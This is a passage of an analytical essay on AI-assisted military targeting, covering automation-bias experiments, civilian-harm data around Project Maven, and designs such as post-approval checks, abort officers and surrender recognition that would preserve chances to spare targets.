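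Someone who reviews individual people could have a similar problem even if he can reject a target. He might remove a man from the strike list because he suspects the software has confused the man with a cousin. If nobody corrects the data, the software may nominate the man again the following week, when someone else is on duty. If each reviewer independently has an even chance of spotting the mistake, there is only a one in eight chance that three reviewers in a row will reject him. A rejection would protect him much better if it stayed in force until somebody addressed the reason for it.

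### Power to recall an approved strike

In the invented case, the reviewer approves the nomination at 1:40 a.m. and goes on to the next. At 20 seconds a name, he reviews another 60 people before the tracker places the man's phone at his house at 2:00, and 60 more before the bomb hits at 2:20. If someone called him about the man, he might not remember the case.

For the first 20 minutes, nobody has to be thinking about the man, because the software is waiting for his phone. Suppose police arrest him at 1:50 and his brother takes the phone home. The police now know a decisive reason not to bomb the house, but the operations officer gets an alert that the man has arrived there.

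From 2:00, that officer has more power over the strike than anyone else in the story. He can decline to assign the aircraft, ask for a camera on the house, or call the police station. But he may be arranging several other strikes, and nothing on his screen gives him a reason to call the police. The crew comes next. It can delay or refuse if its orders allow, and it may be able to see the street, but it probably knows the least about the man. Once the crew releases the bomb, only someone who can steer it can intervene.

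News from outside has to travel along this chain. Suppose a police officer realizes at 2:05 that the army may be after his prisoner. He calls a liaison officer, who calls the targeting staff, who call the operations officer, who radios the crew. If each call takes three minutes, the crew hears at 2:17, three minutes before the bomb is due, and the people in the house live. If the police officer starts at 2:10, the message arrives two minutes too late. He also has to suspect that a strike is coming before he can call anyone, and armies have good reasons to keep strikes secret.

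Faster targeting leaves less time for a message like this, but also less time for anything to change. If a crew dropped its bomb two minutes after someone had checked on the man, he would be unlikely to have been arrested or hurt in between. In Sparrow's terms, the leash would be tight. Speed does most damage when an army gains it by skipping the last check, and we can't tell whether an army has done so from its boast about going from days to seconds.

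Even a commander with time and authority may not hold fire, as the September 2025 boat strike showed.

### Pressure to agree

Commanders can pressure reviewers openly, for instance by demanding more targets. Automation bias is a subtler pressure. Researchers can measure it in experiments, but so far they have mostly tested people who have never approved a strike.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to take part in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, a volunteer saw eight images, one at a time for 650 milliseconds each, marked as showing either enemies or civilian allies. One image then came back without its mark, and the volunteer had to say from memory which kind it was. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the volunteer could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The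 volunteers didn't know that the robot's advice was random.

The first experiment had 135 participants, who met either a physical robot or a projected one. The second had 423 participants online and varied how human the robot seemed.

| When the robot disagreed | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers changed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Volunteers reversed their decision about killing | 61.9% | 66.7% |
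| Accuracy before and after the advice | 72.1%, then 53.8% | 65.0%, then 41.3% |

The volunteers' first answers were right more often than not, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually wrong.

These are large effects, especially as the robot had warned people that it could make mistakes. But the volunteers couldn't check their answers because the mark had gone, and on average they rated their confidence in their first answer at only about 55 out of 100. Deferring to a partner that seemed competent wasn't foolish. Holbrook and colleagues note that they were not trying to model how armies identify targets. Their volunteers were also more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse, so the robot could more easily persuade them to spare a target than to kill one.

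In the same year Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. Kahn and Horowitz write in their later paper that overreliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. People who knew more about AI trusted it more appropriately.

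The later paper is the most relevant to armies. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had ten or seven seconds to judge each of ten aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail, then received advice and could change the answer. In the easier rounds, all the features they needed were at least partly visible, so they could check the advice themselves.

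In those rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right. In a separate analysis of only the trials where the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. By either measure, the cadets were about half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice.

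Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice (in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public) far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. That comparison deserves little weight because the study counts anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice. The cadet total of 516 trials is about what one would expect if the study counted every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Many of the "rejections" may therefore come from people who were already right and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

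Even the untrained public followed the AI's wrong advice in the aircraft test far less often than Holbrook's volunteers followed the robot's, so training doesn't explain most of the gap between the two sets of experiments. A likelier explanation is that people could check the aircraft against a guide, though the experiments differ in other ways too. If this is right, a reviewer who can open the intelligence behind a nomination should resist bad advice fairly well, even under time pressure, while one who sees only a score has little basis for questioning it.

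The cadets are also imperfect stand-ins for officers at war. They were students, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and each made ten judgments, whereas an officer might make hundreds in a night. They changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% when testing was still under way). That is sensible, but it also means that an army can increase deference just by telling its officers that a program is reliable. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, and they would blame senior commanders for the result.

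The aircraft test measured only what psychologists call errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old data may have made an error of omission. A crew that didn't look for raised hands because no alert had appeared would be making one too. Errors of omission probably matter most after a strike has been approved, and the cadet study does not address them.

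### Maven in Syria and Somalia

Laboratory studies can't show whether AI targeting leads to more civilian deaths. The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, looked for signs that it does in the early history of Project Maven, the program that led to the Maven Smart System.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) begins with the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The commander made the decision to attack, but he was responding to a software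 detection that did not identify the people in the vehicle.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes Airwars data on alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Recorded strikes rose from 64 to 153, and civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

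Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike. Finding more targets was one of Maven's aims, so it may also have contributed to the increase in strikes.

But the rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The looser rules reportedly began nine months before Maven arrived, so they also cover part of the "before" period, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. And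 because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, outsiders can't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't.

The death toll is also contested. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions in Somalia since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. The November 2026 article includes no response from the Pentagon. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

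Shabibi's narrower claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is a fair reply to anyone who says it did. But the figures don't show that Maven caused the rise. They also concern software that finds objects in video, so criticism of Maven based on them doesn't apply to a tool that scores people by their phone contacts. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one military system often don't apply to another.

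### Whether automation frees time for judgment

Defenders of AI targeting can point out that people made terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but a crew under extreme stress overruled it. People also kept the Minab school on a target list for years. Officers can approve a list made by tired colleagues as hastily as one made by a machine.

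The defense also argues that if software watches the drone video, analysts can spend their attention on the cases that need it. Stanley recalls that before Maven, analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching this video for small anomalies. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) lists a lighter mental burden on decision-makers among the main reasons supporters give for these systems. A rested analyst with a well-organized file is surely more likely to notice that a man has left an armed group than one in the fifteenth hour of a shift.

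Whether this happens depends on what an army does with the time it saves. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had needed more than 2,000 people, and the corps needed about 20. This suggests that the corps used much of the efficiency gain to work with fewer people. If an army assigned a tenth of the 1,980 people it no longer needed to reviewing names, and they were qualified, they could spend half an hour on each of 37,000 names in about 12 working days.

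An army can also use the time saved to carry out more strikes. If software halves the work of preparing a nomination and commanders respond by asking for twice as many, each reviewer is as busy as before. A commander who is losing a war may want this, but he can't then claim that the software has given his officers more time to think.

The armies could produce the evidence to settle much of this. They could compare how long reviewers spent on each name before and after the software arrived, and whether they opened the underlying intelligence. Rejection rates would also help, if read with care. If a tenth of 37,000 nominations are wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject 3,700. A unit that rejected only 50 would have missed nearly all the mistakes, but a unit that rejected 3,700 might have rejected the wrong names. The armies could also add names they know to be mistaken to the list and count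 how many the reviewers catch. Repeating the test on lists made by human analysts would show whether reviewers are better at catching mistakes in those.

Records of strikes that someone called off after approval would be the most useful evidence about recall. If a unit had carried out thousands of strikes and never stopped one after approval, it is more likely that nobody was checking the targets, or that nobody who checked could stop a strike, than that every target stayed lawful and unchanged until the bomb fell.

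## Rules and designs that could preserve the chance to refrain

To make approved strikes easier to stop, an army could start by looking at the target again just before the bomb drops. In the invented case, the aircraft's camera would be pointed at the house by 2:15, and the crew would hold the bomb until somebody had studied the picture.

A look from the air mostly reveals reasons to refrain that are visible outdoors. The crew might see the man walk out with his hands up, or neighbors carrying him to a car. They would learn almost nothing about a man lying in bed, so the second look ought to include the records too. Suppose again that police arrested the man at 1:50 and his brother took the phone home. A search of the detention register at 2:15 would take seconds and save the brother. The same search could cover hospital admissions and any intelligence that had arrived since the approval.

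Once an army has connected its databases, searching records takes very little effort. Watching a house with a drone is harder, because the drone can't watch another house at the same time, the man may leave while the crew waits, and an aircraft that lingers near working air defenses may be shot down. A force facing these limits might reasonably skip the drone surveillance and still search the records.

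In its discussion of autonomous weapons, the ICRC says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own. The duty to call off an unlawful attack applies to all weapons, not only autonomous ones.

A second strike on a target should require a separate decision. In a footnote, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* suggests two ways to stop autonomous weapons from leaving no survivors. An army can give the weapons some means of recognizing people who are out of the fight, or use them only for single strikes that can't hit anyone the first blast has wounded. The second idea carries over easily to strikes that humans approve. Each approval would cover one attack, and another would require a live picture and a new decision. Under this rule, some targets would survive the first bomb and escape.

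### Someone who can call off the strike

The person who takes the second look needs the power to act on it, and other people need to know who he is. For each strike, an army could name one officer who can abort it until the weapon hits or can no longer be diverted. In the earlier example, a police officer's message passed through four calls of three minutes each. If he could call the named officer directly, and that officer radioed the crew, a message sent at 2:10 would arrive at 2:16 instead of 2:22. This would not produce new information about the man, but the officer could act on any reason to spare him once somebody reported it.

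A lot depends on whether a crew that can't reach the officer goes ahead with the strike or waits for him to confirm it. Waiting is safer for the man in the house, but it would let an enemy who could jam the radio protect all his fighters. A force might sensibly vary the default by target, so that the crew waits if the target is a junior member asleep at home and goes ahead if the target is someone about to launch a missile at a city.

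The ICRC argues that to protect civilians, an attacker may sometimes have to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that doesn't. The same reasoning favors a bomb that the crew can steer into an empty field after release, though such bombs cost more and an army may run short of them.

### Review standards and refusals

A minimum review time is easy to write into an order, but a reviewer can wait it out without looking at the evidence. It would be better to specify what he must see before he approves a name. This might include the evidence behind the score, the date of the newest evidence, the man's age, and the local commander's answer about whether anyone could arrest the man. Software could also show the best evidence against its own nomination, such as six months of steady work without a call to the group. People seem to resist bad advice better when they can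 check it.

These standards would mainly help people who have left the group, children, and men whom police could arrest. They would not protect someone who surrenders after the review. Their main drawback is the analysts' time they require. A force could save that time for the harder cases by having software send back any nomination whose newest evidence is a year old.

Protecting reviewers who decline to approve a strike is the remedy most closely tied to mercy. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, so the law supports a reviewer who stops a strike on a surrendering man. A reviewer who declines a lawful strike out of pity has much less legal support, because armies can punish soldiers for disobeying lawful orders. An army could promise not to penalize such refusals. This would protect the reviewer's conscience, but it might not save the target if the declined name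 simply goes to the next reviewer, as Graves's rifle went to his sergeant.

A refusal would protect the target only if it stood until a senior officer had read the reviewer's reason and overruled him. This rule would also partly answer Zając's objection that low-ranking soldiers have no authority to put their comrades at risk, because someone with that authority would make the final decision. It would delay some urgent strikes, and some of the men it spared would go on to kill people. A commander could reassign a reviewer who declined every strike.

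### Limits on striking people at home

An army could also restrict attacks on people in their homes. This protects families, which may be the best reason for it. It also makes planners consider whether anyone could arrest the target instead, and helps people who have quit fighting.

In the earlier example of a strike list with 1,000 names, 675 of the 900 active fighters are away from home on a typical night, while all 100 men who have quit are at home. A force that struck only at night and never at homes would hit none of the men who had quit. But fighters are usually harder to find away from home. If the force could locate only a tenth of those who were away, it would find about 70 fighters a night, compared with 225 at home.

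A complete ban would also give the enemy a refuge, and commanders might start running the war from home. A workable limit would need exceptions for a man directing attacks from his house, and perhaps for a senior commander whom nobody can arrest. The two sides would probably never agree to such a rule, for the same reasons that earlier attempts to protect sentries failed. But a force can adopt one for itself if it can accept losing some targets, and a force with complete control of the air often can.

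### Mercy by rule

A commander can also spare people in advance through rules of engagement that forbid, for example, attacks on people suspected to be children or on fighters below a certain rank, even when the law would permit those attacks.

Zając thinks the most important chances for mercy lie in setting the rules. He expects humans to remain at the top of the chain of command, where they could adjust the rules, even if machines did the fighting. He would give autonomous weapons special rules for places where they are likely to meet child soldiers or people forced to fight, and let any human troops with them switch off full autonomy when the rules were inadequate. He also suggests that children may be fairly easy for machines to recognize, because a very short combatant is probably a child. Height would be a better guide for a six-year-old than for a tall 15-year-old, however, and a date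 of birth would be more useful for someone indoors. Zając thinks that, in general, the people who write the rules need to fully appreciate the value of life, but those who merely obey them do not.

A rule can spare far more people than individual pity can. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 people on a list are junior members. A rule that excludes them spares all 800, whereas reviewers who took pity on one person in 200 would spare five. The rule also doesn't depend on who is on duty. At the one-in-50 risk imagined earlier, sparing the 800 would lead to about 16 deaths, which the commander could weigh openly against the lives he saved. But the enemy would adapt. If armed groups learned that their opponents never attacked children, they would have a reason to give children more dangerous work, so a rule protecting children would probably need an exception for immediate threats.

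The case against relying on rules is that nobody considers the individual. A rule covers only the reasons its author thought of, and no staff officer would have written an exemption for a man running along a trench holding up his trousers. A rule that spares junior members also does nothing for a company commander who has decided to send his men home. Heyns wanted a human to decide afresh each time, but a rule is another decision made in advance. A single order can also withdraw a rule and remove protection from thousands of people overnight, whereas it is harder to order a reviewer to stop feeling pity.

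These are real losses, though an adult who chose to fight has no right to ordinary mercy and so can't complain that the rule overlooked him. Children and people forced to fight have a stronger claim to be spared. A general rule can satisfy that claim without anyone deciding whether to show mercy, but somebody still has to look at each person to tell whether the rule covers them. They may have to determine whether a boy is 15 or 19, or whether a man drives a truck for the group or commands a platoon.

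An army can combine a rule with human discretion by letting reviewers spare people whom the rule allows it to attack, while forbidding them to approve attacks on people whom the rule protects. Reviewers could then act on reasons for sparing someone that nobody foresaw, though the army would lose a few more targets than with the rule alone.

### Four proposals for machines that miss a surrender

Sparrow considers four ways for armies to use autonomous weapons that can't reliably recognize surrender.

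An autonomous weapon could be designed to require **human permission** before it attacks. Sparrow points out that unless it needed permission for every attack, it could still kill people whose surrender it had failed to detect. If it did need permission every time, it couldn't attack when communications failed or when events moved too fast for a human to decide well, and by the usual definition it would no longer be autonomous. In machine-nominated strikes, a human already approves each target, but approval protects a surrendering man only if the approver can see him at the time, and the reviewer in the invented case can't.

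**Restricted targets or weapons.** John Canning, an early American advocate of this approach, suggested programming unmanned weapons to attack only other unmanned systems, forces that are firing, or the enemy's weapons rather than the people using them. An army could also give them non-lethal arms. Sparrow replies that armies would have little reason to build machines that fight only other machines, and that enemy troops would soon learn to stop shooting when an unmanned weapon came near, as they would be entitled to do. An attack on a gun may also kill its crew, and even a rubber bullet can kill if it hits the temple. A rule that allowed attacks only on people who are fighting would protect the man asleep at home, but few armies would accept it because it would end status-based targeting.

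One proposal is a surrender beacon, a transmitter that every unit would carry to signal to machines that it had given up. Sparrow can imagine this on ships, aircraft and tanks, but hardly for every infantryman, and he finds it "wildly implausible" for insurgents. Machines would also have to either treat anyone without an active beacon as a lawful target or still recognize all the older signals of surrender. The first option would be disastrous for soldiers who had lost their beacons, though he allows that an army that adopted the system might have done all it was obliged to.

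A wanted man usually carries the phone that the software is tracking, and he could use it to signal surrender. An army could publish a number for fighters to call or text, and suspend a strike when a message came from a phone on its target list. This would help people who knew or suspected that they were targets, and it might also give men who had quit fighting a way to say so. The army would need to protect callers from their own group, which might kill them, and limit how long a strike stayed suspended so that one text message couldn't protect someone indefinitely. It would also have to keep accepting surrender by raised hands.

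**Restricted domains.** Sparrow thinks the most promising proposal is to limit autonomous weapons to settings where they are unlikely to attack someone who is surrendering. Aircraft fighting each other have no widely accepted way to surrender, so there is no established signal for a machine to miss. The American CAPTOR mine attacked only submerged submarines, and because submarines surface to surrender, it was very unlikely to hit one that had surrendered. Under this restriction, armies could use autonomous weapons for far fewer purposes. Sparrow finds surrender hardest for machines to recognize among infantry and irregular fighters in cities and jungles. That category includes a member of an armed group who is at home in a city.

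### How reliable a machine would have to be

Sparrow also sets out three possible standards for calling a machine reliable at recognizing surrender. It might have to do as well as human soldiers actually do, do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or be nearly perfect. The second standard is higher than the first because real soldiers are sometimes careless or don't bother to check.

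Suppose human crews miss 20 of every 100 surrenders visible from the air, and careful crews would miss only eight. A machine that missed ten would meet the first standard, doing as well as actual crews, but not the second, doing as well as careful ones. Sparrow thinks people who judge the rules of war by their results should accept the first standard, because such a machine would already save lives. Those who think the rules express what soldiers owe each person should insist on at least the second, since an army owes a surrendering enemy no less when it sends a robot. The case for a third standard, near perfection, is that a surrendered enemy has a right to complete protection, and that machines, unlike humans, have no obvious upper limit on how well they can see. Sparrow doesn't choose among the three.

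The second standard seems right for software that assists a human, provided it applies to the human and the software together. A program that misses one surrender in ten may still be worth having if it notices some that the crew would have missed.

In 2015 Sparrow expected recognizing surrender to remain hard for robots for perhaps several decades. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is more optimistic and cites 2015 reports that South Korean sentry systems could demand surrender aloud and recognize several signs of it. A spoken demand makes the task easier because it lets people know that a machine is watching and that they need to respond. The ICRC doubts that machines can manage the harder cases. It warns that a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it and fire.

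*Humanity's First Exam*, a general test from late 2026, gives some idea of what machines can now see, though it is not a battlefield test. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less there than on text. The test was built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores probably understate how well models handle easy questions in general. The inconsistency is still a concern, because a crew circling a house needs software that recognizes raised hands from every side.

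Models do much worse when they have to work out what people are doing and why. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people on 522 questions about pictures and videos, including one about why a person had stopped running after a bus. The best model answered 53.6% correctly and people answered 93.1%. On questions about social understanding, the figures were 46.1% and 89.1%. Most models also did worse on video than on still images. People scored high partly because Guo and colleagues kept only questions whose answers all the reviewers agreed on. Real signals can be less clear, as when lawmakers disagreed about why the men on the overturned boat were waving.

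*HumanSightBench* (2026) found that machine vision is uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities. Before the test included that model, all eight others had failed 16% of the items on all three runs.

This is weak evidence about any particular military program, because such a program might use infrared video and be trained for a single task. But it does suggest that machines will recognize raised hands before they can reliably tell why a man is waving a bedsheet.

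### Software that warns the reviewer

Software that detects surrenders doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful if it only prompts a human to look. Suppose two men try to surrender during 1,000 strikes, and the software detects 90% of surrenders but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other strikes. The crews would get about 50 false alarms and probably two real ones. If each took two minutes to check, the false alarms would take less than two hours in total, which is little time to spend to save two lives. An enemy who faked a surrender to fool the software would gain very little, because a human would decide what to do next.

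The main danger is that crews might dismiss an alarm without looking because they had seen 25 false ones for every real one. They might also take the absence of an alarm as proof that nobody was surrendering. The ICRC says that technical safeguards on autonomous weapons don't by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions, and the same should hold for an alarm.

Injury is harder to flag than surrender because an injured person can look asleep from the air. The software could still search for indirect signs, such as a relative's call about an accident. For a man at home, warnings based on records would probably save more lives than warnings based on images.

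### What would remain if machines saw better

Machines might come to recognize surrender and incapacity better than any human reviewer, and be able to stop an attack when they did. It would then be false that only a person can ensure these conditions lead to restraint. Critics who care about surrendering soldiers would have good grounds to demand the machines, since an army that kept relying on human reviewers would protect those soldiers less than it could. Sparrow's worry that nobody checks the particular target would also mostly disappear, because the machine would check each one.

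The argument about mercy would hold even for a machine that stopped for every raised hand, because that machine would still shoot the man in the bath. But if attackers don't owe ordinary mercy, Shany and Shereshevsky have a better position than Heyns, and the loss of that mercy is one harm to weigh against the lives the machines would save.

Better recognition of surrender also wouldn't change the claims to mercy of children and people forced to fight, because those claims don't depend on surrendering. It would hardly affect the man asleep at 2 a.m., who isn't going to surrender. He would still depend on whether someone had checked that he belonged to the group and had called the police station two streets away.
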